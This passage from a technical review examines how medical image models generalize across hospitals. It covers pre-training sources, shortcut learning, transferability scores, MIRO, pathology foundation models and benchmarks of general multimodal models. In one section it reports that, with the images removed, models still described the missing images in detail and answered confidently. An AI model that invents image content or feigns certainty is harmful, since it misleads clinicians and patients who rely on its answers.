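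Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, concluded instead that only pre-training on images of the same kind as the target beats ImageNet. Krones fine-tuned a small vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH. Some versions first had an extra stage of pre-training on 100,000 medical images. In most cases this stage used no labels and trained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of each image. The table gives AUC averaged over five conditions.

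| Pre-training | NIH | Vietnam | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 59.1% | 74.7% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 80.5% | 80.7% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 76.7% | 65.5% | 83.7% | 69.5% |
| Chest X-rays, no labels | 81.8% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays, no labels | 82.0% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, then retinal OCT, no labels | 80.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 72.3% |
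| ImageNet, then chest CT, no labels | 79.7% | 77.0% | 87.2% | 71.9% |

Only comparisons between rows are informative about robustness. The models scored higher in Spain than on familiar data, presumably because the Spanish test set is easier or has a different mix of diseases, so differences between columns do not measure the effect of the shift.

Adding unlabelled chest X-rays to ImageNet pre-training raised AUC by 1.5 points on the familiar NIH images and by 2.4 to 10.7 points at the other hospitals. The Vietnamese result is the least certain, because the ImageNet-only model's score there varied by several points between runs. The extra X-rays in these rows came from a Boston hospital that supplied none of the fine-tuning or test images, so pre-training on chest X-rays helped even at hospitals the model had never seen.

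An extra stage of pre-training on chest CT, which shows the same organs by a different technique, did not help and may have done slight harm. Krones suggests that it made the network forget some of what it had learned from ImageNet. Without ImageNet, pre-training on images of a different organ was still far better than no pre-training. A transformer that started from random weights and then learned to reconstruct retinal OCT scans scored 80.3% on the NIH X-rays, almost as much as one pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs.

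The results of Krones and of Juodelyte and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, a network trained from random weights on labelled chest X-rays did worse than one trained on ImageNet. Labels for a few conditions may teach a network only what it needs to tell those conditions apart, whereas reconstructing an image requires it to learn about the whole image. This explanation is a guess, because the networks also differed.

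ImageNet pre-training also improved ResNet-50, by 2.9 points on familiar data, 7.3 in Vietnam and just over 2 in Spain and at Stanford. In 2019, ResNet-50 gained nothing on familiar X-rays, but Krones had a third as many X-rays and kept fine-tuning short, which makes a good initialization more useful. Changing the training algorithm seems to help less than changing the pre-training. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tried eight algorithms on chest X-rays from four sites, and none consistently beat ERM at a site left out of training.

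### Misleading features

A model can also score well on familiar data because it has learned a shortcut. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ImageNet and RadImageNet networks differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. They fine-tuned both to detect lung masses on a few hundred X-rays or CT images. In some training images with a mass, they added a small text tag, smoothed the picture slightly or added faint noise. For testing, they instead altered every image without a mass. A model that had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a mass would then get the answer backwards.

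The two kinds of network performed about equally well on images like the training set, but on the reversed images, performance fell further with ImageNet pre-training than with RadImageNet. As the share of tagged positives in the CT training set rose from zero to 100%, AUC on the reversed test fell from 84% to 2% for ImageNet and to 22% for RadImageNet. With smoothing, it fell from 70% to 1% for ImageNet and from 83% to 60% for RadImageNet. An AUC of 2% means that the model ranks a healthy image above a diseased one in 98% of pairs.

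Juodelyte and colleagues also tried a more realistic shortcut, selecting chest X-rays so that being female correlated with having a collapsed lung. The difference was smaller but still clear, with RadImageNet ahead by 12 points on average when the correlation was reversed. When the shortcut was noise added to X-rays, both networks failed to a similar extent. The researchers attribute this to RadImageNet containing no X-rays. That cannot be the whole explanation, since RadImageNet was more robust on X-rays when the shortcut was tags, smoothing or sex.

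The researchers suspect that ImageNet teaches networks to look for features such as lettering, which helps to identify a computer keyboard. However, networks that started from random weights did about as badly on the CT images as those pre-trained on ImageNet. RadImageNet may therefore have protected networks against the shortcut without ImageNet having made them more prone to it.

This can be reconciled with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pre-training generally does not correct misleading patterns in the task data. In *Source Matters*, only images with a mass had a tag during training, so a tagged image of a healthy lung could not have come from the training data. By Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, that makes the shift out-of-support. Because the task data contained no counterexample to the shortcut, the starting weights had more influence over what the network learned. The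 advantage of RadImageNet might have been smaller if some healthy lungs had also had tags.

### Predicting a good match

With so many exceptions, a developer would like to know in advance which pre-trained model suits a task. Transferability scores are meant to predict this without the cost of fine-tuning every candidate. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed one that requires only a single pass of the labelled target images through each pre-trained classifier:

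LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · N(xᵢ)_z )

N(xᵢ)_z is the probability that the pre-trained classifier gives to its own class z for image xᵢ. P(y | z) is the probability of the medical label y given class z, estimated from the same n images. The score measures how well the classifier's classes predict the medical labels.

Suppose an ImageNet classifier has only two classes, "jellyfish" and "radiator", and half the X-rays show pneumonia. The classifier gives every X-ray with pneumonia an 80% chance of being a jellyfish and every healthy one a 20% chance. Then P(pneumonia | jellyfish) is 0.8 and P(pneumonia | radiator) is 0.2. The inner sum for an X-ray with pneumonia is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and by symmetry it is the same for a healthy one. The LEEP score is therefore log 0.68, or about −0.39. A classifier that gave every X-ray a 50% chance of being a jellyfish would score log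 0.5, or about −0.69. The first classifier is the better candidate, even though its classes are unrelated to lungs.

In *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023) tested seven transferability scores on brain tumours, breast tissue and skin lesions. They fine-tuned ten ImageNet networks for each task, trying 75 combinations of settings per network, and compared the resulting ranking with the one each score predicted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On brain tumours, a score called LogME reached 0.58, meaning it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, while LEEP reached 0.09, hardly better than chance. But LogME's correlation was negative on skin lesions, and no score was reliable on all three tasks.

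LEEP did much better at predicting accuracy on images of breast tissue and skin lesions from new sources. For that test, however, Chaves and colleagues used labelled images from the new source to calculate the scores on networks they had already fine-tuned, and a developer with those labels could measure the accuracy directly.

Juodelyte and colleagues designed a score for medical images that multiplies a measure of how well a network's features separate the classes by a measure of how readily its early layers would change during fine-tuning. When they ranked pre-training datasets, the score had the highest correlation with performance after fine-tuning on 8 of 11 tasks, though its lead over most of the other scores was not statistically significant. When they ranked different networks pre-trained on ImageNet, their score and several others mostly had negative correlations. The researchers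 had to reverse the predictions to get positive correlations for most tasks, which a developer who has not yet fine-tuned the networks would not know to do.

The rankings that the scores try to predict may be part of the trouble. Claßen and colleagues tested seven existing scores on random samples from eight medical datasets and found that they agreed poorly with the results of fine-tuning. With 5% of a breast ultrasound dataset, or about 27 images, LogME ranked a network pre-trained on blood cells as the best candidate for some samples and the worst for another. The fine-tuning results were also unstable, with the same network coming third, sixth or tenth of twelve depending on which breast images the researchers used. On some datasets the order hardly matters. For example, every candidate reached an AUC of at least 99% when classifying blood cells.

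A more reliable score would still not solve the problem for domain generalization, because all these scores need labelled images from the target. A score based on images from the source hospitals can at best predict which model will do well at those hospitals, and of the two ResNet-50s with ImageNet weights, the one that did better on CheXpert did worse on the NIH images.

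## Lymph-node slides and diabetic retinopathy: the assumption tested on medical images

Lew and colleagues warned at the end of their work on GESTUR that an ImageNet model may not even loosely approximate the oracle for medical images. A year earlier, Cha and colleagues had tested MIRO on such images. The bound behind MIRO gets looser as the pre-trained model gets further from the oracle, so they chose Camelyon17, for which that distance was probably large. It is a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs.

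### Five hospitals and three scanners

The task in Camelyon17 is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. The WILDS version has 455,954 patches from five Dutch hospitals, and half of the patches show tumour. Each hospital is a domain. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026), the hospitals differ in staining protocol, scanner and laboratory procedures.

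The scanners vary less than this suggests. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the hospitals used the same 3DHistech model, one used a Hamamatsu scanner and one a Philips. When researchers hide one of the three 3DHistech hospitals, the training data still include slides from the same kind of scanner at the other two, so only two of the five tests involve a new scanner.

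Cha and colleagues trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, with these results:

| Pre-trained model | Method | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MIRO | 97.5% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| SWAG, RegNetY-16GF | ERM | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
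| SWAG, RegNetY-16GF | MIRO | 97.4% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 90.9% | 95.3% |

They conclude that MIRO learns robust features even when the task is far from the pre-training data. But with ImageNet weights, almost all of the gain came from Hospital 5, where accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Across the other four hospitals, it rose by an average of 0.1 points and fell slightly at two. Each figure averages three runs, and the table does not show how much the runs varied. With SWAG weights, the gain was more even, and MIRO was ahead at every hospital.

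### What a gain of 0.7 points can show

The penalty did no harm on average, though its effect on cartoons and sketches might have suggested that it would. One possible explanation is that some ImageNet features are useful for tissue images. Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet features were useful in the lowest layers of networks trained on retinal photographs, and MIRO's penalty also covers the lowest layers.

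A less favorable explanation is that MIRO ignored most of the ImageNet model's features and trained much like ERM. The learned variances make this possible because they let the penalty shrink on any feature that the task changes a lot. MIRO's accuracy would then be close to ERM's, as it was at four of the five hospitals.

A third possibility is that the penalty helped by restraining training in general, as a smaller learning rate might have done. Cha and colleagues published the learned variances for the five DomainBed datasets and the effect of λ for four of them, but they published neither for Camelyon17. Large variances would support the second explanation. A stand-in with random weights would be a good test of the third, because it has no learned features.

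The tuning also slightly favoured MIRO. To save computing time, Cha and colleagues tuned only λ in this experiment, choosing from four values, and left the learning rate and other settings at their defaults. ERM has no λ, so it apparently ran with only one configuration.

Comparing the two pre-trained models is more informative about the oracle assumption than comparing the two methods. On DomainBed, replacing the ImageNet network with SWAG raised MIRO's average accuracy from 65.9% to 74.1%, which removed about a quarter of its errors. On Camelyon17, the same change lowered MIRO's accuracy from 95.6% to 95.3%, and ERM also did slightly worse with SWAG.

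Pre-training on billions of Instagram pictures thus gave SWAG no visible advantage on the lymph-node slides. If SWAG had done better on DomainBed only because its network was larger and better designed, some of that advantage should have carried over to the slides. It did not, which suggests that the pre-training data's coverage of the target domains mattered. The evidence is not conclusive, because accuracy was already high and memory limits forced Cha and colleagues to halve the batch size for SWAG.

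### Training at a single hospital

Four source hospitals make the task fairly easy. Nielen and colleagues trained networks at one hospital at a time and tested them at each of the others. The average accuracy was 87.4% for a ResNet-50 and 87.0% for a vision transformer, compared with 98% to 99% for the transformer on held-out patches from its own hospital. (Patches from the same slide may have been on both sides of that split, which would make the second figure too high.)

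Accuracy depended heavily on the training hospital. The transformer trained at Hospital 1 averaged 95.3% at the other four, while the one trained at Hospital 2 averaged 74.5% and scored only 58.8% at Hospital 5, where guessing would give 50%. Both papers probably number the hospitals the same way, since both build on DomainBed's code. If so, a transformer trained at Hospital 1 alone averaged 95.3% at Hospitals 2 to 5, while MIRO's ERM baseline averaged 94.4% there with four source hospitals. Ordinary differences in network and training can therefore matter as much as the 0.7 points MIRO added.

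Nielen and colleagues also looked at how the networks failed. The ResNet-50 trained at Hospital 2 called 85.0% of the patches from Hospital 5 normal, though only 49.6% were, so it found at most 30% of the tumour patches. The researchers explain that the features of tumour patches had drifted across the classifier's learned boundary into the region for normal tissue.

Much of this damage could be reversed without labels. Nielen and colleagues adjusted each network on unlabelled patches from the new hospital to make its predictions there more confident. The usual version of this technique often made the network give every patch the same label. Their version, DSBR, gives equal weight to the two predicted classes, tumour and normal. It raised average accuracy to 96.5% for the ResNet-50 and 95.6% for the transformer.

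This is not domain generalization, because the network is given the target hospital's images before the test. Equal weighting also suits a dataset in which exactly half of the patches show tumour, which is unlikely in a clinic. Still, the networks had evidently learned most of what they needed to recognize tumours, but lacked information about how slides from the new hospital look. An ImageNet model cannot supply that information, however strongly MIRO pulls the network towards that model.

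The same adjustment helped less when the type of cancer changed. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues introduced the HistoPantum dataset in 2024, along with a benchmark of domain generalization algorithms for pathology. The dataset has 281,142 patches from cancers of the bowel, ovary, stomach and uterus, and each type is a domain. Networks trained on one type averaged 86.6% and 87.1% on the others, about the same as across hospitals, but DSBR raised these figures only to 89.9% and 88.8%.

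Developers can also build knowledge of the likely shift into training. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared domain generalization algorithms on MIDOG22, a dataset for detecting dividing cells, in 1,260 training runs. The best method was ERM with random changes to the staining of the training images. Two general-purpose algorithms, RSC and EQRM, came next, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 75.7% and 75.2%. The lead was small, but varying the stain is much simpler than either algorithm and doesn't require approximating an oracle model.

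### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from high blood sugar, and doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). In *DGM-DR*, Matsun, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) applied MIRO's objective to this task, using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet as the stand-in. They acknowledged the large shift from natural images to retinas, but expected the stand-in to help because they thought its features were richer than those in any medical dataset.

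They used four collections of retinal photographs from India, America and France, training on three and testing on the fourth. The table's third column gives the share of healthy eyes, which is also the accuracy of a model that labels every image healthy.

| Hidden dataset | Images | Always "no disease" | ERM | DGM-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 88,702 | 73.7% | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| APTOS | 3,657 | 49.3% | 62.8% | 65.4% |
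| Messidor | 1,200 | 45.5% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Messidor-2 | 1,744 | 58.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Average | | 56.7% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 5.25 points over the previous best method, DRGen. But ERM beat DRGen by 4.6 points, so the gain over ERM was 0.65 points, with better results on two datasets and worse results on two. Averaging weights with SWAD added another 0.3 points.

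On EyePACS, by far the largest dataset, both methods were less accurate than a model that always answers "no disease". They may still have learned something, because a model that finds many real cases can lose accuracy by raising false alarms. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success here, and the AUC that Raghu and colleagues used for retinal photographs would have been more informative.

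Matsun and colleagues also present DGM-DR as more stable than ERM because its standard deviation is 2.4 points rather than 4.3. They describe these figures as variation between runs, but they match the spread of accuracy across the four datasets. The spread is smaller partly because DGM-DR is less accurate than ERM on EyePACS, the dataset where ERM did best.

DGM-DR lost its advantage when the task was only to separate diseased eyes from healthy ones. It averaged 80.0% to ERM's 83.6%, with a difference of 7 points on APTOS. Matsun and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs are needlessly complex for such a simple problem. But if the ImageNet model were close to an oracle for retinas, staying near it should help with both the simple task and the harder one.

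The effect of λ is harder to explain. With an ImageNet stand-in, a stronger pull had lowered accuracy on cartoons and sketches, and one would expect the same or worse on retinas. Instead, average accuracy rose steadily:

| λ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63.5% |
| 0.01 | 65.1% |
| 0.1 | 67.2% |
| 1.0 | 67.6% |

Matsun and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet's low-level features are valuable for retinal images and hard to learn from a small dataset. That is plausible, since a model tested on EyePACS learns from only about 6,600 images in the other datasets. However, at λ = 0.001 the penalty is so weak that DGM-DR should behave almost exactly like ERM, yet it scored 3.5 points lower. Either the two methods differed in some other way or results vary by several points from run to run. In either case, a gain of 0.65 points over ERM is too small to count as evidence that the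 pre-trained model can stand in for the oracle.

These accuracies also come from the hidden datasets. If they guided the choice of λ = 1.0, the result is slightly too favourable to DGM-DR. The paper criticizes DRGen for much the same practice.

Matsun and colleagues tried five other pre-trained models as stand-ins for the oracle, none of them medical. SWAG scored 66.5%, CLIP's vision transformer 66.3%, two ImageNet networks trained without labels 65.9% and 62.7%, and CLIP's ResNet-50 63.7%. All scored below the original ImageNet network. As on Camelyon17, pre-training on far more web data brought no benefit, though Matsun and colleagues had to halve the batch size for SWAG and kept training short. They did not report ERM results for these networks, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty helped with any of them.

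Any stand-in for the oracle may leave some of the error. Graders marked 21% of the eyes in Messidor as severe and none as having the most advanced form, while in Messidor-2 they marked 4% as severe and 2% as having the most advanced form. The two datasets may contain different patients, but their graders may also have used different thresholds for "severe". If they did, the same photograph could have a different correct label in each dataset, and no single model could label it correctly in both.

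### Models pre-trained on pathology slides

For tissue slides, the obvious remedy is to approximate the oracle with a model pre-trained on tissue. Pathology foundation models learn from slides, mostly without labels, and the largest have over a billion weights and were trained on millions of slides. Filiot and colleagues describe these models as a clear improvement on the ImageNet networks that pathology researchers used before. They say the largest are more robust to changes of scanner and stain because their training data is varied.

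These models have seen the missing domain, but they have also learned to recognize hospitals. De Jong and colleagues measured this on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and computed a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, which would result if, on average, 37 of a patch's 50 neighbours shared its cancer type and all 50 came from its centre. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2.

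A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's features identified the cancer type 83.0% of the time and the centre 99.3% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that wrong type came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases, against 20% expected by chance. Phikon-v2 was among the best models at identifying cancer types despite being one of the least robust. Since every centre appeared in both the training and test data, some of that accuracy may have depended on recognizing the centre, which would not help at a new centre.

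Encoding the hospital would do no harm if a classifier learned to ignore the features that make each hospital's slides look different. De Jong and colleagues doubt that these features can be cleanly separated, because they probably overlap with those that describe disease, and because hospitals treat different groups of patients. They also found that logistic regression, which can give unhelpful features a low weight, tended to fail on the same patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital they came from.

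Later work supports their concern. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure of how robust a model's features are. It finds that, across 20 models, this measure closely tracks how much the classifiers built on those features rely on shortcuts. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

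That case comes from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the public benchmark PathoROB. The benchmark covers 34 medical centres and uses a different version of the robustness index, on which 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarizes the results for twenty models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877. The correlation between robustness and the amount of training data was 0.692, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Even together, standardizing the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in accuracy across centres.

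### Removing the hospital's signature

One part of PathoROB uses slides from the same five hospitals as Camelyon17. Filiot and colleagues, who work at the pathology company Waiv, scored ten models on it before and after fine-tuning them to be less sensitive to scanners and stains:

| Model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| H0-mini | 0.717 | 0.842 |
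| H-Optimus-0 | 0.703 | 0.933 |
| AquaViT | 0.673 | 0.865 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |

All ten models were pre-trained on pathology images, yet their scores before fine-tuning ranged from almost 0 to 0.86. Pre-training on the right kind of image therefore does not determine whether a model's features reflect the disease or the hospital.

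For Phikon-v2, the signature seems to come largely from the scanner. Filiot and colleagues clustered its features without using any labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the diagnoses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour. Features from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals formed one each. After fine-tuning on data from none of these hospitals, the scores were 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour.

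When features from different scanners form separate clusters, they violate Ruan and colleagues' condition that features have the same support in every domain. The training slides then do not determine how a classifier should treat slides from a new scanner.

Greater robustness did not make the features less useful overall. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose slightly from 54.9 to 56.6, as did the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity, from 0.398 to 0.411. The 43% improvement reported in the paper's abstract appears to refer to a score based on the models' rankings, which can change a lot when the underlying results change little. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also reduced the signs of dataset-specific information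 in a pathology model's features by training a small add-on with heavily altered images.

A pathology model would be a natural stand-in for the oracle when applying MIRO to Camelyon17, but the choice of model would matter a great deal because MIRO's penalty does not distinguish features that describe tissue from features that identify a scanner. With the original Phikon-v2 as the stand-in, the penalty would favor preserving the hospital's signature, the kind of feature that staying close to an oracle was supposed to remove. The fine-tuned version would be a better candidate, but its higher index shows only that its features are better arranged. A developer would still have to measure accuracy at a hospital left out of training.

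## General multimodal models reading medical images

A pathology model handles one kind of image. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept almost any image together with a question in words, and they answer without further training on the task. This is closer to the original idea of an oracle, a single predictor for every domain, than any stand-in that MIRO or GESTUR used. (MIRO itself could not use the commercial models, because it compares features inside the network and the companies sell access only to the output.)

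Researchers began testing such models under distribution shift soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) compared it with CLIP and two other multimodal models. For one experiment, the researchers chose images from domains where GPT-4V had done well, reasoning that these images were probably in its pre-training data or similar to it. This reasoning uses accuracy to infer what the pre-training data covered, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a model does well in a domain it has never seen.

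Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time performed poorly outside common training domains in tests that included medical and molecular images. Adding a few solved examples to the question helped significantly. But the benefit was not robust when the examples came from a different domain than the test image, and those are the only examples available to a developer with no images from the target hospital.

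### Difficult diagnoses

Progress since then has been fast. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists, trainees and AI models to diagnose 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, GPT-5 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%. Two months later the same group, CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same unpublished cases. It scored 51%, according to the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It beat the trainees by about three cases, which could easily be chance, and trailed the radiologists by about sixteen.

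RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and that the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with high confidence would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and almost matched the radiologists on accuracy, so much of its remaining gap in score came from answering cases where it should have said "I don't know".

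Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) report weaker results in *ClinEdge*. They tested seven systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, through the same interfaces patients use. No system passed more than eight cases. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed seven, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five.

Differences between the tests could explain the contrast. RadLE requires only a diagnosis, whereas many ClinEdge cases also require an acceptable treatment plan. The ClinEdge doctors included a case only if it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. All 224 graded answers came from AI systems, so there is no human result to compare with the low scores. The scores show that the systems fail on cases selected to be hard for them, but give little indication of how often such cases occur in a clinic.

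### General and specialised models

Current general models perform very unevenly across medical tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general systems with models designed for particular tasks. The table includes three of the general systems. Each row has its own metric, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialised model |
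|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating findings on chest X-rays | 61.5 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 81.8 |
| Locating structures in 3D scans | 73.9 | 38.0 | 24.4 | 59.4 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 57.1 |

On pathology, where the human score was 82.0, even the best general model is far from an oracle. The general models could often find and outline a cell nucleus but not identify its type, a fine distinction that pathologists spend years learning to make. The metric averages over classes, so mistakes on rare types count as much as mistakes on common ones.

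The same models did very well on exam-style medical questions with images, where GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0% and the human reference was 45.5%. The "reference model" for that task was GPT-5.6 Sol, another general model, so the result is not evidence that general models have overtaken medical ones.

*Sage-Med* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 medical multimodal models with 29 general ones on 45 public benchmarks, some of them text-only. The general group had the higher average on 43 of the 45. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.5%, and the best existing medical model, Hulu-Med-235B, averaged 59.8%. Part of this gap must come from the size and quality of the underlying models. Between two models that each use 3 billion weights at a time, the general one led by only 2 points, 58.2% to 56.2%.

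Narrow specialist models beat the general models at two of Rasheed and colleagues' three tasks, but medical models meant to answer any medical question mostly do worse than the general models. The Decoder describes the same weakness in RadLE 2.0, where medical and open-weight models attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

The Sage-Med researchers, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, then built their own medical model. On unpublished data from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data, it averaged 57.7% over nine tasks, compared with 51.2% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It identified the disease in photographs of the ear canal and eardrum 41.4% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on predicting whether a melanoma would spread, at 76.8% and 75.3%. The researchers are not neutral judges, since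 they built the model and assembled the tests. Still, the ear result is evidence against the idea that the strongest general models already cover all of medicine.

### Answers without the image

A high benchmark score is evidence that a model can read images only if the model needed the images to answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and asked Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini the same questions. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among those where they kept the most. They often described the missing images in detail as they answered.

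These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because they include lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 36% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. Random guessing cannot explain that result, and the model evidently inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

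Rasheed and colleagues also use MedXpertQA-MM, one of the three medical benchmarks, apparently as part of the exam-style test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0%. Some of that score may therefore reflect medical knowledge and clues in the text. An older result is consistent with this. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 67% on the exam from the text alone and 72% with the images.

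Images improve a model's accuracy much more in some domains than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured this gain in ten domains and found that it ranged from 1 to 77 points, which a single average over many benchmarks does not show.

Removing the image is a crude test, because a model may behave differently without one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. Suppose the question is whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the model correctly answers yes. After the swap, the answer should stay the same if the new patient also has fluid and change if not.

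They tested five open-weight multimodal models this way. Three of them used the X-ray only partly. They kept 74–78% of their correct answers when the correct answer stayed the same, but changed only 48–54% when it reversed. A fourth, Mistral Small 4, changed its answers about equally often in both cases. The fifth, a medical model called LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question.

Much of this did not show up in ordinary accuracy. On one group of questions, where every finding was present in the X-ray, a language model given only the text scored 91.8%, higher than all the multimodal models that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The most accurate system at detecting findings was a set of simple classifiers on features from RAD-DINO, an image-only network for radiology.

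Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may use images better. The swap needs no access to a model's weights, so anyone could run it on those commercial models. Another check is whether a model refuses to answer when the image is useless. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave open models a "none of the above" option and found that most did not reliably choose it when the mammogram was missing, blank or replaced by an unrelated photograph.

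### Undisclosed training data

A general model that passes all these checks on retinal photographs has read the images, but it may have learned to do so from millions of other retinal photographs. The companies behind the leading models do not disclose their training data in enough detail to rule this out, so the model's success cannot count as generalization to an unseen domain.

Medical images are probably well represented in the training data. The Sage-Med researchers collected more than 200 public medical datasets and 25 million documents, including papers, books and web pages. A company that collects data widely from the web would get much of the same material unless it filtered it out. Some models may also have been trained on test questions. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the question raised accuracy significantly. They attribute this to the models having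 learned the dataset's patterns and some leaked test items.

Unpublished cases, like those in RadLE, guard against leaked answers, as do the synthetic images that *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) uses to test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. But neither makes the domain unseen. A new chest X-ray is still a familiar kind of image, as a new sketch was to a CLIP model whose training data contained millions of drawings.

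Failures are equally hard to interpret. In ClinEdge, systems from different companies often missed the same finding, and Sharma and colleagues suggest a "shared training distribution" as the cause. Pairs of systems agreed on whether they passed or failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. But the 66.8% figure holds only if all cases are equally hard. If some cases are harder than others for any reader, the systems will agree more often than that even if their training data are entirely different.

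ClinEdge also contains direct evidence that some failures have other causes. Six scenarios appeared twice with the same patient and images, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers, the system passed in one format and failed in the other. In a case about the cervical spine, all seven systems passed the open version, but six failed the multiple-choice one. A lack of similar images in training does not explain those six failures, because the same systems passed with the same images in the open version.

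The closest thing to a test of missing data is a comparison within *Sage-Med*. The researchers started from Intern-S2-Preview, a general scientific model, and trained it further on medical data. These are the two models' accuracies on unpublished hospital data:

| Task | Before medical training | After medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Throat cancer stage, from single MRI slices | 50.4% | 62.7% |
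| Throat cancer stage, per patient | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| Change between two chest X-rays | 64.8% | 82.1% |
| Retinal disease | 64.1% | 70.7% |
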